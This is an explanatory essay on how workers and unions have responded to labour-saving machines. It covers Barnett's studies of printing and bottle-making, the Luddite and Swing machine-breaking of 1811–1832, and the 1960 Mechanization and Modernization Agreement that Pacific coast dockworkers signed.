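# How workers and unions have judged labour-saving machines, from the Luddites and the dockworkers to AI

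## How can a machine lower a worker's pay, and what can workers do about it?

A labour-saving machine produces the same goods or services with fewer hours of human work. For more than two centuries workers have opposed such machines, delayed them, or bargained over the terms of their use. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in the 1810s, dockworkers on the Pacific coast of the United States negotiated over cargo-handling machinery around 1960, and unions today make demands about artificial intelligence. The people in these disputes tended to ask what machinery would do to them, while economists have mostly asked what it does to pay and employment across a country, and the answers can differ.

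### Where the loss comes from

The most obvious loss is displacement, in which a machine takes over a task and a worker loses a job or some hours. In *Chapters on Machinery and Labor*, the American economist George Barnett (1926) studied four machines in printing, stonecutting and bottle-making and estimated the effect of each on the hand-workers. One attendant on the later models of the Owens automatic bottle machine made as many bottles as eighteen glass-blowers.

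Other machines keep the job but let less trained, lower-paid people do it, which is called deskilling. Barnett quotes the mathematician Charles Babbage, who observed in the 1830s that hand-weaving took physical strength and tending a power loom did not, so the mills hired women and teenagers. Canada's postal workers had a similar complaint in 1972, when their union began urging the public to boycott the new postal codes. The codes were used by an automated sorting system. According to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a pro-union research institute, the staff who ran that system earned significantly less than the hand-sorters before them.

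A worker can also keep their job and skill but earn less if the machine lowers the product's price. This affects pieceworkers most directly. Early in the twentieth century, all but one of the main American makers of glass fruit jars had switched to machines. The last one began running a plant with non-union labour, and the blowers' union, afraid of losing the firm's other plants, cut its rates for hand work by 45 per cent. Barnett reports that the firm brought in machines the next year anyway.

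Finally, a machine can weaken workers' bargaining power. Displaced craftsmen looking for work make it harder for those still employed to maintain their rates of pay, and an employer can threaten to install a machine without ever doing so. The labour historian Jason Resnikoff told the journalist Marta Checa, in *Workers must challenge the narrative of tech progress*, that employers also use machines to outsource work, reorganise it and make people work harder. This was his judgement as a historian, and he gave no figures. Such losses are hard to measure because they are often pay rises that workers never received.

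### A workshop with twenty workers

Average pay can rise even when a machine lowers some workers' pay. In an invented example, a weaving workshop employs ten skilled weavers at £40 a week and ten labourers, who prepare the yarn and carry the cloth, at £20. Average pay is £30. Each weaver makes ten pieces of cloth a week, which sell at £8 each. The owner then installs power looms that anyone can learn to run in a few weeks and that need no separate labourers. All twenty people now tend looms at £32 a week and make twenty pieces each. Weekly output has risen from 100 pieces to 400, and the price has dropped to £4. Average pay has risen to £32, but the skilled weavers each earn £8 a week less than before.

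The labourers are £12 a week better off. The weavers, none of whom has lost a job, are £8 a week worse off, a fifth of their former pay. For a weaver with twenty working years left, at fifty weeks a year, that comes to £8,000 before any discount for the wait; for one about to retire it is very little. Barnett reckoned the loss in much this way. He valued a craft's skill at the discounted sum of all the future pay its members could expect above the unskilled rate, and he counted any part of that sum lost to a machine as "displacement of skill", whether or not anyone was out of work. (Displacement below has the narrower sense of lost jobs or hours.)

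The example optimistically assumes that sales quadruple when the price halves. Many nineteenth-century economists, from Jean-Baptiste Say onwards, thought that cheaper goods would usually bring in enough extra sales to employ as many workers as before. Barnett doubted this because the price also has to cover the machine and the materials, which cost as much as ever, so it falls by a smaller percentage than the labour in each piece. In the workshop, the labour per piece fell by 75 per cent and the price by 50. If customers went on spending the same total on cloth, they would buy only twice as much, or 200 pieces. Ten people could make them all, and the other ten would have to leave.

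The ten weavers are incumbent workers, meaning they were in the trade when the machine arrived. A young person who joins a year later at £32, with no craft to lose, may think it a good job. But some later entrants train for the old craft while it is disappearing. Many of the apprentices whom American bottle-makers took on between 1908 and 1912 were later forced out. Barnett therefore argued that introducing a machine slowly does not by itself reduce the total loss. Incumbents can use their skill for longer, but the loss passes to later entrants unless the trade stops recruiting or its members can move to other work that uses their skill.

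### Two meanings of "compensation"

In American usage, "compensation" often means wages and benefits. The printers' union used it this way in 1888, when it met to consider typesetting machines and asked that operators receive "compensation equal to that paid hand compositors". The word can also mean making up for a loss, and a dispute about machinery can involve both. Below, "pay" means wages and benefits for work done, and "compensation for loss" means money or security given to someone because a machine took away their work or lowered the price of that work.

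In the workshop example, each weaver's £32 a week is pay. If the owner gave each of the ten weavers a further £8 a week for as long as they stayed, that would be compensation for loss. It would cost £80 a week, or 20 pence on each piece of cloth, when the price of a piece has just fallen by £4. A payment like this on every unit that a machine makes or handles is called a royalty. There is enough money in the example to fund one, but nothing in the market obliges the owner to pay it, and most of the bargaining in these disputes has been about whether and how to make employers pay.

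### What workers can do

One response is to destroy the machine, either to remove a competitor or to put pressure on an employer. The historian Eric Hobsbawm, quoted by the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot".

Workers can also resist the machine itself. They may strike, forbid members to touch it, or hold on to work rules, which are agreed or customary limits on how people do a job, such as the number of workers on a task or the size of a load. Critics call a rule that requires more workers than the task needs "featherbedding". Firemen on diesel locomotives became a common example, because the engine had no fire to stoke but their union insisted that they ride along as assistants to the driver. *The Attitude of Trade Unions Towards Technological Changes* (Peitchinis, 1983) recounts that a spokesman told a Canadian conciliation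 board in the 1950s that firemen were to "see their craft die and their organization disappear". A union built on one skill has little reason to accept a machine that replaces that skill, because the union could disappear along with its members' jobs.

A third option is to compete with the machine by accepting lower pay, as the jar-blowers did. American printers mostly declined to do this against the linotype, a typesetting machine, because their president estimated that matching it would take pay cuts of 40 to 60 per cent.

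Workers in a craft can also claim the job of running the machine. This succeeds most easily where their old skill still helps. A linotype cost nearly the same to run however much type it set, so a quick, trained operator was worth a printer's pay. The automatic bottle machine's speed did not depend on its attendant, so an employer gained almost nothing by hiring a glassblower to tend it.

Unions can also agree to machines in exchange for compensation. In a buyout of work rules, a union gives up its rules in return for money, pensions or job security; the Pacific coast dock agreements are the best-known case. Instead of cash, workers may get an income guarantee, a promise to pay for a set number of hours whether or not there is work. They may also get a promise that the workforce will shrink only by attrition, meaning that the employer does not replace people who retire or leave but dismisses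 nobody. Strong unions were already setting terms for machines by the 1920s. The New Republic's *Labor Response to Machines* (1927) describes unions that accepted machines if the operator's pay did not fall and the change came slowly enough to avoid marked unemployment. Some unions settle for much less. Resort workers in Las Vegas, who had authorised a strike, accepted retraining and advance notice of automation, while dockworkers in Rotterdam struck to protect their jobs. Parker (2022) compares the two cases in *Unions and the Political Economy of Automation* to show that not all unions respond to automation by opposing it.

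Workers can also turn to the government. In 1977 the Quebec Federation of Labour asked for a law requiring up to two years' notice of technological changes that would cause layoffs. Earlier, printers in Kansas had used political influence to keep the linotype out of the state printing office for a time.

Sumner Slichter, an American labour economist, sorted union policies towards new machinery into obstruction, competition and control in *Union Policies and Industrial Management* (1941). Destroying machines or refusing them counts as obstruction, and accepting lower pay counts as competition. Control covers both running the machine and limiting the displacement it causes, so it includes many cases where workers sell their consent. Appealing to the legislature fits less well, because Slichter was writing about what unions and employers settle between themselves. With James Healy and Robert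 Livernash, he later listed five attitudes: encouragement, willing acceptance, adjustment (bargaining to cushion the effects), competition and opposition.

Peitchinis reports how American unions divided among those five responses in a 1979 study by Doris McLaughlin. Willing acceptance accounted for 48.9 per cent, opposition for 24.5, adjustment for 23.9 and encouragement for 2.7. No union chose competition. The opposition figure counts first reactions, which McLaughlin found usually gave way to acceptance or adjustment. But a friendly attitude did not mean that a union had won much. At about the same time, only a third of collective agreements at large Canadian manufacturers provided for retraining and for guarantees of wages or employment.

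In Canada, Peitchinis found that unions in growing industries favoured even large technical changes, while unions in shrinking industries were hostile even to small ones. *Union Attitudes to Labor-saving Innovation* (Dowrick and Spencer, 1994) reached a compatible result with a mathematical model of firms that bargain with unions and compete with a few rivals. In the model, a union tends to oppose a new machine when it cares more about jobs than about pay and expects employers to hire few extra people as labour costs per unit fall. Opposition is more likely from a union that covers a whole craft or industry where competition is weak than from a union confined to one firm in a competitive industry. A firm with a better machine can take customers from its rivals, and its own workers may gain from that, but a union with members at the rival firms has to count their losses as well.

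### Barnett's four machines

How much do these choices matter? Barnett could compare trades that had met their machines in different ways.

| Machine | Hand-workers whose output one operator equalled | Who ran it | What happened to the trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linotype | 4 | Printers | Few losses after the first years; pay and hours improved |
| Semi-automatic bottle machine | 4 | Mostly machine apprentices, with some blowers | Few left the trade; pay kept up with similar trades |
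| Stone-planer | 8 | Few stonecutters | Probably half left between 1900 and 1910; pay of the rest only slightly affected |
| Automatic bottle machines | Up to 18 | Mostly unskilled attendants at first | Blowers and semi-automatic operators fell from nearly 10,000 in 1907 to about 1,500 in 1924; pay fell far behind |

Barnett attributed the differences to how fast the machine spread, how easily workers could move within the trade, how much demand grew, how many workers the machine could replace, and how far it still needed the old skill. Union policy mattered far less. The stonecutters fought the planer and the bottle-blowers' union cooperated with its employers, but both lost many members. He concluded that displacement depended on factors "almost entirely beyond the reach of union policy", though unions were much better at protecting the pay of members who kept their jobs.

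Even there, the outcome depended largely on the employer. The stonecutters worked for contractors with little equipment, and the other building unions backed them, so they held their rates even though half the jobs in the trade disappeared. Bottle manufacturers had invested heavily in hand plants that would be nearly worthless unless piece rates came down, and they were ready to break with the union to get the cuts.

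Barnett's sample of four machines is small, and all four were introduced in trades with old and powerful unions. The comparison gives good reason to think that the machine and the market determined how much workers lost, but it cannot show how workers without a union would have fared. Barnett also did not examine cash buyouts like those that dockworkers later negotiated.

The main disputes taken up below, in order of date, are these:

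| Period | Workers | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| 1811–1816 | English textile workers | Knitting frames, shearing frames and power looms |
| 1887–1904 | North American printers | Linotype |
| 1942–1944 | American musicians | Recorded music |
| 1940s–1950s | American coal miners | Cutting and loading machines |
| From the late 1950s | Dockworkers on the Pacific coast and elsewhere | Cargo machinery and the shipping container |
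| 2023–2026 | Screenwriters and workers in many other trades | AI |

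## What did the English machine-breakers object to?

Between March 1811 and April 1817, textile workers in the English Midlands and North smashed machines in the name of Ned Ludd, a leader who probably never existed. John Russell (1906), in *The Luddites*, traced the name to a Leicestershire man who had supposedly wrecked his father's knitting frames in a rage. Kevin Binfield (2004), in *Luddites and Luddism*, considers it unfair to the original Luddites that people now use their name for anyone who dislikes new technology. Binfield has edited some 200 documents from the Luddite districts, including threatening letters, declarations and poems. He describes skilled workers who attacked machines because employers were using them to cut pay and make inferior goods. That description fits the Nottinghamshire knitters well, but it fits the wool-finishers of Yorkshire less well because they faced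 a new machine that did their job.

### Petitions and old laws

Workers in these trades had been asking for help for decades. In 1786 four men published a petition in the Leeds press on behalf of thousands of woollen workers, complaining about scribbling machines, which prepared raw wool for spinning (*Leeds Woollen Workers Petition, 1786*, Modern History Sourcebook). They calculated that one machine did as much in twelve hours as ten men. Because it ran day and night, it did the work of twenty men but needed only eight, four per shift, so twelve lost their work. The petitioners counted 170 machines south-west of Leeds, assumed nearly as many again in other directions, and estimated that 4,000 men were out of work. Assuming that each man's family also had a boy who could no longer find an apprenticeship, they put the number of people who had lost a living at 8,000.

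The petitioners did not account for the extra sales that cheaper cloth might bring. But they had a good answer to people who told them to learn another trade. Somebody would have to feed their families during a second apprenticeship, and by the end of it another machine might have taken that trade too. They also complained that the machines left the cloth threadbare. They asked only that anyone with the power to stop the machines discourage their use, and did not ask for compensation.

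The cloth merchants of Leeds, by contrast, met in October 1791 to discuss machines for dressing, or finishing, cloth and issued a broadsheet supporting them. They noted that many such machines were already at work in the county, and that manufacturers there and in five other counties had ordered many more.

Workers could also point to the law. Tudor statutes required a seven-year apprenticeship, limited the number of looms a weaver could own, and banned the gig mill, a machine that raised the nap on woollen cloth before shearing. A royal charter of 1663 allowed the framework knitters' Company to inspect goods, license apprentices and prosecute people who undercut prices or sold substandard work. The charter still had some force. Binfield notes that in 1808 the Company won a case at King's Bench, one of the highest English courts, against a man who had set up shop without being a freeman of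 the trade.

But Parliament was moving away from this kind of regulation. When the knitters' petitions for a law to regulate their trade failed in 1778, Nottingham workers rioted and threw machines into the streets. Parliament rejected a minimum wage for weavers in 1808, repealed the gig-mill ban in 1809 and dropped the old apprenticeship rules in 1814. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 had also made it a crime for workers to organise for higher pay.

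### Nottinghamshire: low prices and bad stockings

Framework knitters, also called stockingers, made stockings on a frame, a hand-worked knitting machine that William Lee invented in 1589. They worked for merchants called hosiers, who often owned the frames and charged the knitters rent.

In February 1811 knitters began breaking into shops and disabling knitting frames by removing small parts called jack wires, without wrecking the machines. On 11 March, after a peaceful gathering in Nottingham, a crowd in the nearby village of Arnold smashed the frames. Attacks continued almost nightly for several weeks, stopped over the summer, and resumed in November after a bad harvest. By the end of February 1812 the knitters had destroyed 624 frames.

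Their main target was the wide frame. According to Hozumi (1956), in *Some Notes on the Luddites*, hosiers had used wide frames to make pantaloons and fancy stockings. When demand for both collapsed, they had knitters use the frames to produce broad sheets of fabric, which other workers cut up and sewed into cheap stockings. A good stocking came off the frame in one piece, without a seam. The "cut-ups" were flimsy and lost their shape, and as they flooded the market they lowered the price of good stockings too. The knitters also objected to the hiring of "colts", people who had not served the seven-year apprenticeship. In public negotiations that December, they asked the hosiers to restore piece rates and frame rents to their earlier levels, but the talks failed.

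The Nottingham magistrates understood much of this. In February 1812 they wrote to the Home Office, the department responsible for public order, in a letter that appears in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?* They explained that in many places a fifth of the framework knitters had been out of work before the trouble started. Some hosiers gave these people work at reduced prices, and hosiers who paid the full price were then undersold in London. Corn became scarce at the same time. The frame-breakers targeted the frames of hosiers who paid "the under-price" and wide frames in general, and they seldom touched other property. When one of them took some cloth from a house at Clifton, somebody returned it the next day.

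The knitters' own letters are similar. In one that Russell transcribed, from "Robin Hoods Cave", a writer signing himself Joe Firebrand objected to the goods three masters were making, "those bad articles Single Press & 2 Course Warp", and threatened to burn the masters out of their homes for producing them. He gave them fourteen days to finish the work in hand and said that he and his friends had risked their lives for "the good of the Trade".

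Other writers used legal language. A "Declaration" by the framework knitters, dated 1 January 1812, claimed that the powers granted by their 1663 charter overrode an Act of Parliament against frame-breaking. In the song "General Ludd's Triumph", the trade votes unanimously to sentence the guilty frames to death, and Ludd is the executioner.

A secret committee of the House of Lords blamed the disturbances partly on "the use of a new machine". The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond later replied that Nottingham had no new machinery, only what the men saw as an illegitimate use of an old machine, the wide frame. Hozumi thought the Hammonds went too far, because the wide frame saved labour whatever its age, as the *Annual Register* had reported at the time. He was right about the labour. But the knitters also cared whether the stockings had seams, and they spared the frames of hosiers who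 paid well. They would have had no reason to do either if they had only wanted to keep their jobs.

The machine-breakers did not always spare employers who paid the full price for work. In January 1812 armed men broke five frames in George Ball's workshop at Lenton, and his workmen signed a statement that they had all been paid the full price. They may have signed to please him, but the magistrates admitted that they could find no motive for some of the attacks.

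### Yorkshire: the shearing frame

The most active Luddites in the West Riding of Yorkshire were croppers, who finished woollen cloth by cutting the nap smooth with hand shears weighing forty or fifty pounds. The gig mill and the shearing frame threatened their work. The shearing frame cut the nap with two or more pairs of shears fixed to it, and according to Hozumi it did the work of four men. Binfield writes that the frames needed much less skill than hand cropping but produced lower-quality cloth.

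The croppers wanted the machines gone. In the early hours of 6 March 1812, thirty or more men with blackened or disguised faces entered a cloth-dresser's house at Linthwaite. A servant, John Sykes, swore before a magistrate that they broke ten pairs of shears and a brushing machine. Their leader warned that if they came back and found any machinery set up, they would blow up the premises.

From April the Yorkshire Luddites attacked mill owners as well, and raided houses for weapons. They failed to break into Rawfolds Mill, and soon afterwards George Mellor and others murdered the mill owner William Horsfall. A leaflet that circulated in Yorkshire early that year called on croppers, weavers and the public to take up arms against the king, his son and "all Nobles and Tyrants". Binfield suggests that the knitters were more moderate because they had a charter to appeal to, while the croppers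 had only the gig-mill ban, which Parliament had just repealed. He concedes that the charter's effect would be hard to demonstrate.

Officials disagreed about how close Yorkshire came to revolution. A Crown lawyer at the later trials described something close to "actual rebellion". But Earl Fitzwilliam, the Lord Lieutenant of the West Riding, told the Home Office in July 1812 that people had exaggerated the danger (*Report of Luddite activity in Yorkshire, 1812*). *The Luddites and the Combination Acts*, in the Marxists Internet Archive, includes an informer's statement about a man near Barnsley who carried a copy of a Luddite oath that June. If the informer was truthful, the movement had some secret organisation, but that does not amount to a plan to overthrow the government.

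After the violence ended, the cloth-dressers went back to petitioning. In February 1817 a large group of them in and around Leeds told Parliament that machinery had thrown many of them out of work and that they might have to emigrate. Lord Lascelles, who presented the petition, had given them little hope. According to Hansard, he doubted that Parliament could help them, given the state of the woollen industry in other countries.

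### Lancashire: steam looms and dear food

The cotton weavers of Lancashire and Cheshire attacked steam-powered looms, though few factories had them yet. Because the looms stood in large buildings, the attackers needed large crowds, which they often found at food riots. In April 1812 a crowd burned down a mill at Westhoughton, near Bolton. Binfield has also found papers showing that Luddites were active on behalf of the cotton spinners, whom earlier historians had left out.

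Lancashire workers had been selective about machinery before. Between 1778 and 1780 they destroyed large spinning jennies, which suited only factories, but left alone those with twenty-four spindles or fewer, which a family could use at home.

The weavers also had complaints unrelated to machines. In May 1808, after the minimum-wage bill failed, weavers meeting at Royton put out a handbill that blamed the war with France, which had blocked trade, and urged other weavers to stay within the law. John Grimshaw's song *The Hand-Loom Weavers' Lament*, from about 1815, opens with an attack on employers. "You pull down our wages, shamefully to tell," Grimshaw wrote, and he mocked them for promising better times once the wars were over. These weavers blamed the war and their employers, though steam looms may have made it easier for employers to cut pay.

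### Troops and trials

The government deployed 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than Wellington had taken to fight the French in Portugal and Spain in 1808, Eric Hobsbawm notes in *The machine breakers* (1952). Nottingham's town authorities gave a secret committee £2,000 to spend on catching the frame-breakers, without requiring it to account for the money. In reply, "Ned Lud" issued a proclamation on 23 December 1811 that threatened informers with death, which appears in The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*. The threat may not have been necessary, since Hobsbawm reports that nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced a single Luddite, although many small masters must have known who had broken their frames.

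In March 1812 Parliament made it a capital crime to destroy stocking or lace frames. Lord Byron opposed the bill in his first speech in the House of Lords, saying that a conviction would require "twelve butchers for a jury". At Lancaster later that year, dozens of accused Luddites went free, and the government offered pardons to people who swore an oath of loyalty. But at York in January 1813, a special court sent seventeen men to the gallows and others to the colonies. The judge, Baron Thomson, told the court that "evil designing persons" had probably persuaded workers that machinery reduced the demand for their labour and so their wages. He treated this belief as a criminal delusion, although the Leeds petitioners had supported it with figures.

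Binfield argues that the campaigns ended because the government lifted its restrictions on trade with Europe, food became somewhat cheaper, employers made some concessions on pay and machinery, and spies and soldiers helped suppress them. He infers that machinery cannot have been the main cause of the anger, since the anger subsided while the machines remained. This is weaker evidence than the letters, because people who still hated the machines might have stopped breaking them after seventeen hangings.

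### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Machine-breaking returned on a larger scale in the countryside. Threshing separates grain from its husks, and farm labourers did it by hand through the winter, when there was little other work. They earned up to half of their winter income from it. A horse-driven threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-driven one about ten times. From August 1830, beginning in Kent, labourers rioted across England in the name of another invented leader, Captain Swing. They attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of that year and burned a great deal of farm property. The courts passed 252 death sentences, but the authorities did not carry out most of them.

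Threshing machines were already familiar to the rioters of 1830. Carl Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, describes labourers near London muttering threats in 1791 against a farmer who had offered to thresh his neighbours' crops by machine. In many other places, farmers used the machines for decades before anyone attacked them. The rioters' other demands included higher wages, lower tithes (a levy that supported the church) and the closing of parish workhouses.

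Some farmers sympathised, partly because parishes had to support men without work. A magistrates' clerk in Wiltshire reported that farmers were leaving their machines out for the crowds to destroy. The radical journalist William Cobbett had defended machinery in an open letter to the Luddites in 1816, but he changed his mind about threshing machines after the Swing riots. He argued that a parish gained nothing if a machine did the threshing while the parish's labourers did useless work on half-empty stomachs.

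Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used data from 9,674 parishes in England and Wales to try to measure how much threshing machines mattered among the many grievances. They identified machines from advertisements in 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830 and from official farming surveys. They then compared these with a record of more than 3,000 incidents between 1830 and 1832, including arson and attacks on officials as well as machine-breaking. Unrest occurred in 26.1 per cent of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 per cent of the rest. After adjusting for population, occupations, and distance from the first riot, they found that each recorded machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 additional riots, compared with an average of 0.31 riots per parish.

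This could be misleading if farmers avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, or if some unmeasured feature of a parish attracted both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore looked for something that influenced where farmers bought machines but had no other connection with unrest, and chose soil. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers preferred to sow wheat on lighter land, so parishes with heavy clay had fewer machines. These parishes also had fewer riots in 1830, though they had been no calmer than others before then. By this method, they estimated that each additional machine led to 6.4 to 6.6 more riots.

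That second estimate is more than sixteen times the first, but it should be interpreted cautiously. The advertisements missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but advertisements recorded machines in only 36 of them. If newspapers advertised about one machine in nine, each recorded machine represents about nine, and the effect of a single machine would be nearer 0.7 riots. The method also assumes that soil affected unrest only through threshing machines. Wheat parishes did not differ in poor relief, population density or earlier riots, but they may have differed in ways for which no records survive, such as how farmers hired and paid labourers.

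The study gives good evidence that threshing machines caused unrest, but its estimate of how much is much less certain. It also leaves much of the rioting to be explained by other causes. Only about 5 per cent of parishes had a recorded machine, and around nine in ten of the parishes that rioted had none on record. Some of those certainly had machines that nobody advertised. Others may have had none, and rioted over pay or poor relief.

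Caprettini and Voth also found that the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing town as in the more distant half. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land on which labourers used to keep animals. These comparisons do not use the soil method, and the economists call them suggestive, but they fit Barnett's emphasis on how easily workers could move.

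### Bargaining, custom or privilege?

Hobsbawm argued that in many disputes workers had nothing against the machine and wrecked it to put pressure on its owner, which he called "collective bargaining by riot". He was writing against historians who saw machine-breakers as desperate people lashing out at progress. Knitters were scattered across dozens of villages, and poor workers without strike funds found it hard to keep others from taking their places. In 1814 the town clerk of Nottingham explained that knitters at one firm mostly owned their frames, so they could hurt it by withdrawing their work. Most other firms rented frames out, and the surest way to coerce those firms, he said, was to destroy the frames. In coalfields, nobody could replace the strikers while the winding gear was broken. Miners in Northumberland who burned pit machinery in the 1740s won a substantial pay rise.

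Hobsbawm's most persuasive example is the weavers of Spitalfields in London. They rioted against labour-saving looms in 1675, against people wearing printed calico in 1719, against immigrants who worked below the usual rate in 1736, and against cuts to their own rates in the 1760s. Their target changed with the threat to their living. This account fits Nottinghamshire very well, but it fits the croppers and the Swing labourers less well, since they wanted to be rid of a machine and would not have settled for better terms from its owner. Hobsbawm accepted that such hostility existed, but thought that it was weaker than in legend and that small employers often shared it.

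E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), was more interested in what the workers believed they were owed. Historians use his phrase "moral economy" for a shared sense of fair prices, proper work and decent treatment, rooted in custom and old laws. The knitters' appeals to their charter are a clear example. Adrian Randall finds a similar picture in the standard history of the Swing riots, by Hobsbawm and George Rudé, in which labourers defended customary rights against capitalist farming. Thompson conceded that the workers' hostility to industry "may have been backward-looking", but he refused to judge them only by whether they succeeded.

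Workers who mainly wanted higher pay could also claim an ancient right in their letters, so these claims don't prove that custom was their motive. Workers also broke steam looms and threshing machines, which no Tudor statute prohibited. Custom probably influenced how people justified themselves, and which employers they thought deserved punishment, more than it influenced whether they were angry.

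The Nottinghamshire frame-breakers returned stolen cloth and singled out hosiers by the prices they paid, so Russell's older description of frame-breaking as "strange and pitiful madness" fits them poorly. Russell argued that breaking frames destroyed the equipment that knitters lived by and only delayed inventions that would later employ thousands in the lace trade. But those later jobs were of little use to a knitter who was hungry in 1811.

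The related charge that the Luddites were defending a privilege has more substance. In March 1812 a Manchester pamphleteer who signed himself "An Old Weaver" compared them to Thames ferrymen who had rioted against a new bridge. He wrote that thousands of people gained from cheap goods, and asked what right a few had to stop them. He was wrong to suggest that hardly anyone was hurt, and he counted it as a benefit that small children could now earn their keep. But the rules that the knitters wanted back kept other people out of the trade. Employers often put women and unapprenticed workers on the disputed machines, and those workers would have lost their jobs if the Luddites had won. The writer from Robin Hood's Cave, who gave three masters fourteen days to stop making bad goods, did not suggest what their workers should do instead.

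## What did Pacific coast dockworkers get for accepting the container?

In October 1960, dockworkers on the Pacific coast of the United States gave up most of their work rules in return for $29 million from their employers. Their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), led by the Australian-born Harry Bridges, made the deal with the Pacific Maritime Association, which bargained for the shipping and cargo-handling companies. The dockworkers had made these rules themselves, whereas English textile workers had relied on old laws that Parliament repealed after they asked it to uphold them.

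The dockworkers' bargain was called the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement. It came very early in containerisation, the shift from cargo handled piece by piece to cargo in standard steel boxes moved by crane. Containers carried 494,000 tons through the Pacific coast ports in 1960 and 8.7 million tons in 1970. *Can a book written about the 1960s negotiations offer a path...?* (Air Freight News, 2023) cites these figures from Lincoln Fairley, the union's research director at the time.

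### Slings, gangs and "four on, four off"

Before containers, most ships carried their cargo as barrels, bales and crates. Longshoremen on the dock loaded these onto a board or into a sling. A winch lifted each load aboard and lowered it through a hatch to men in the hold, who stowed every piece by hand so that nothing would topple. According to the website Waterfront Action, one ship took 11,088 hours of work before containers and about 850 afterwards.

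The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Industry, 1934-65* (1966) lists three practices among those that the employers wanted to end. Under "four on, four off", the gang that loaded or unloaded each hatch customarily had eight men in the hold, but only four worked at a time while the other four rested. Another practice limited sling loads of many goods to 2,100 pounds. The third applied to cargo that arrived on a pallet, which longshoremen had to set down on the pier and move to another pallet before it could go aboard.

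The rules grew out of a strike in 1934, which gave the union a large say in hiring. Until then, company bosses had picked men from a crowd at the pier, and some of them sold the jobs. Afterwards, a hiring hall sent out the men who had worked least. Employers could get labour nowhere else, so a gang could stop work over a grievance and be fairly sure nobody would replace it. *Automation and San Francisco Class "B" Longshoremen* (Lim, 2015) reports 1,399 of these short stoppages between 1934 and 1948.

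Critics called the "four on, four off" rotation featherbedding. Even Carlsson, who sympathises with the longshoremen, writes in *Mechanization on the Waterfront* that the men who were off drank coffee and played cards. Lim replies that the work was exhausting and that the rotation let men recover and set their own pace. Both accounts are plausible. The employer was paying eight men while four worked, but four men without relief might not have kept up the same speed for a whole shift.

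### Why the leaders changed course

By the mid-1950s the employers had decided that these practices had to end. A congressional subcommittee pressed Bridges about them in 1955, and he warned that his own agreement would achieve little: "Getting people down there to do the work is another thing."

In 1956 the employers refused to discuss a shorter shift until the union made concessions on the rules, and Bridges began to argue for a trade. He told union delegates that machinery had already helped them indirectly, because higher output made pay rises easier to win, and that they should seek a more direct benefit. The following year, after a study of shipping trends, the leadership informally decided to let employers "buy out the property rights" that longshoremen held in their rules (Keesling, 1979, *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends*). According to Carlsson, the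 benefits the union wanted in return included a shorter day for the same take-home pay, better pensions, a guaranteed weekly income, and an assurance that machines would drive nobody out of the industry.

Keesling gives two reasons for the change. Dock labour was so expensive that coastal cargo was moving to trucks and trains, and the leaders feared that if they held out, the government would step in and they would end up with worse terms. They had reason to fear the government, which tried three times to deport Bridges as an alleged Communist. The Congress of Industrial Organizations, a national federation of unions, had expelled the ILWU for supposed Communist domination, so the union could expect little help in a long fight. Fairley, who took part in the negotiations, thought Bridges cared most about preserving the union. Many members were also close to retirement and had good reason to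 prefer a pension to a strike. Lim reports that the members' average age in 1958 was about 50.

Bridges seems to have believed in the machines as well. He wrote the introduction to a brochure that the union and the employers published together. The Western Canadian Lumber Worker's *One Union's plan for automation* (1964) summarised the brochure for other trade unionists. Bridges wrote that machines "lighten labor" and that unions must use them to shorten hours. He added that machines also become cheaper than people and would be a blight unless society learned to "put people first".

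Lim doubts that the union's leaders had to act when they did. Matson, a shipping line that served Hawaii, began carrying containers in 1958, and no other company on the coast was developing them on a large scale. In Lim's view, the union cleared the way for containers more than it responded to them, because its top officers had come to see things as the employers did through ten years of friendly bargaining. Lim is right about the timing, but that does not show that selling the work rules was a mistake. Employers had the most to gain from ending the rules while longshoremen still loaded most cargo by hand. Once containers had replaced slings, employers would have paid little to end a limit on sling loads.

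### What the two sides signed

The dockworkers' union and the employers started with an interim agreement in 1959. The employers put $1.5 million into a fund and hired Max Kossoris, a government labour statistician, to measure how much labour the new methods saved, so that the two sides could share the gain. In 1960 the employers gave up on measuring and offered a fixed price. According to the labour relations scholar Charles Killingsworth, whom Lim cites, they expected to save a great deal but doubted that anyone could easily measure it. A fixed price also meant that they would owe the union nothing more if the savings were enormous.

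The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) allowed employers to change working methods, bring in labour-saving machines and refuse to hire "unnecessary men". The two sides accepted that some men would be idle at times during any job, but expressly ruled out four on, four off "or variations thereof". Longshoremen no longer had to handle the same cargo twice.

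The minimum gang became a boss (in ports that used one), a winch driver, a hatch tender, two men for the slings and four men in the hold. If the men had to move cargo by hand, the employer had to add two men to unload it or four to load it. Hand-loading therefore still took eight men in the hold, but the employer could now keep all eight working.

The union got a narrow ban on speed-up. It covered "an onerous workload on the individual worker" and excluded any rise in output that came from machines, better organisation or the end of the old rules. A longshoreman could complain that his own work had become too heavy, but not that his gang was moving twice as much as before. He generally had to keep working as ordered while the complaint went through the grievance procedure. Men could stop work only over a genuine danger to health or safety, and the union promised that safety would "not be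 used as a gimmick".

In return, the employers agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years, or $27.5 million in total. The $1.5 million from the interim agreement brought the fund to $29 million. If longshoremen stopped work in breach of the agreement, the employers could withhold up to $13,650 for each day of the stoppage, roughly one day's share of the annual payment.

The union called $3 million of each year's money the men's "share of the machine". That share paid for retirement, disability and death benefits. A man with 25 years' service received $7,920 if he worked until 65, or he could retire at 62 and draw the same total at $220 a month until 65. Retirements also left more work for the remaining men.

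The employers paid the other $2 million a year to buy out the work rules, and this money was to fund an income guarantee. If the new methods cut a longshoreman's work, the fund would make up his pay to the equivalent of 35 hours a week at the basic rate, or $111.65 a week in 1963. The employers also promised not to lay anyone off because of the machines.

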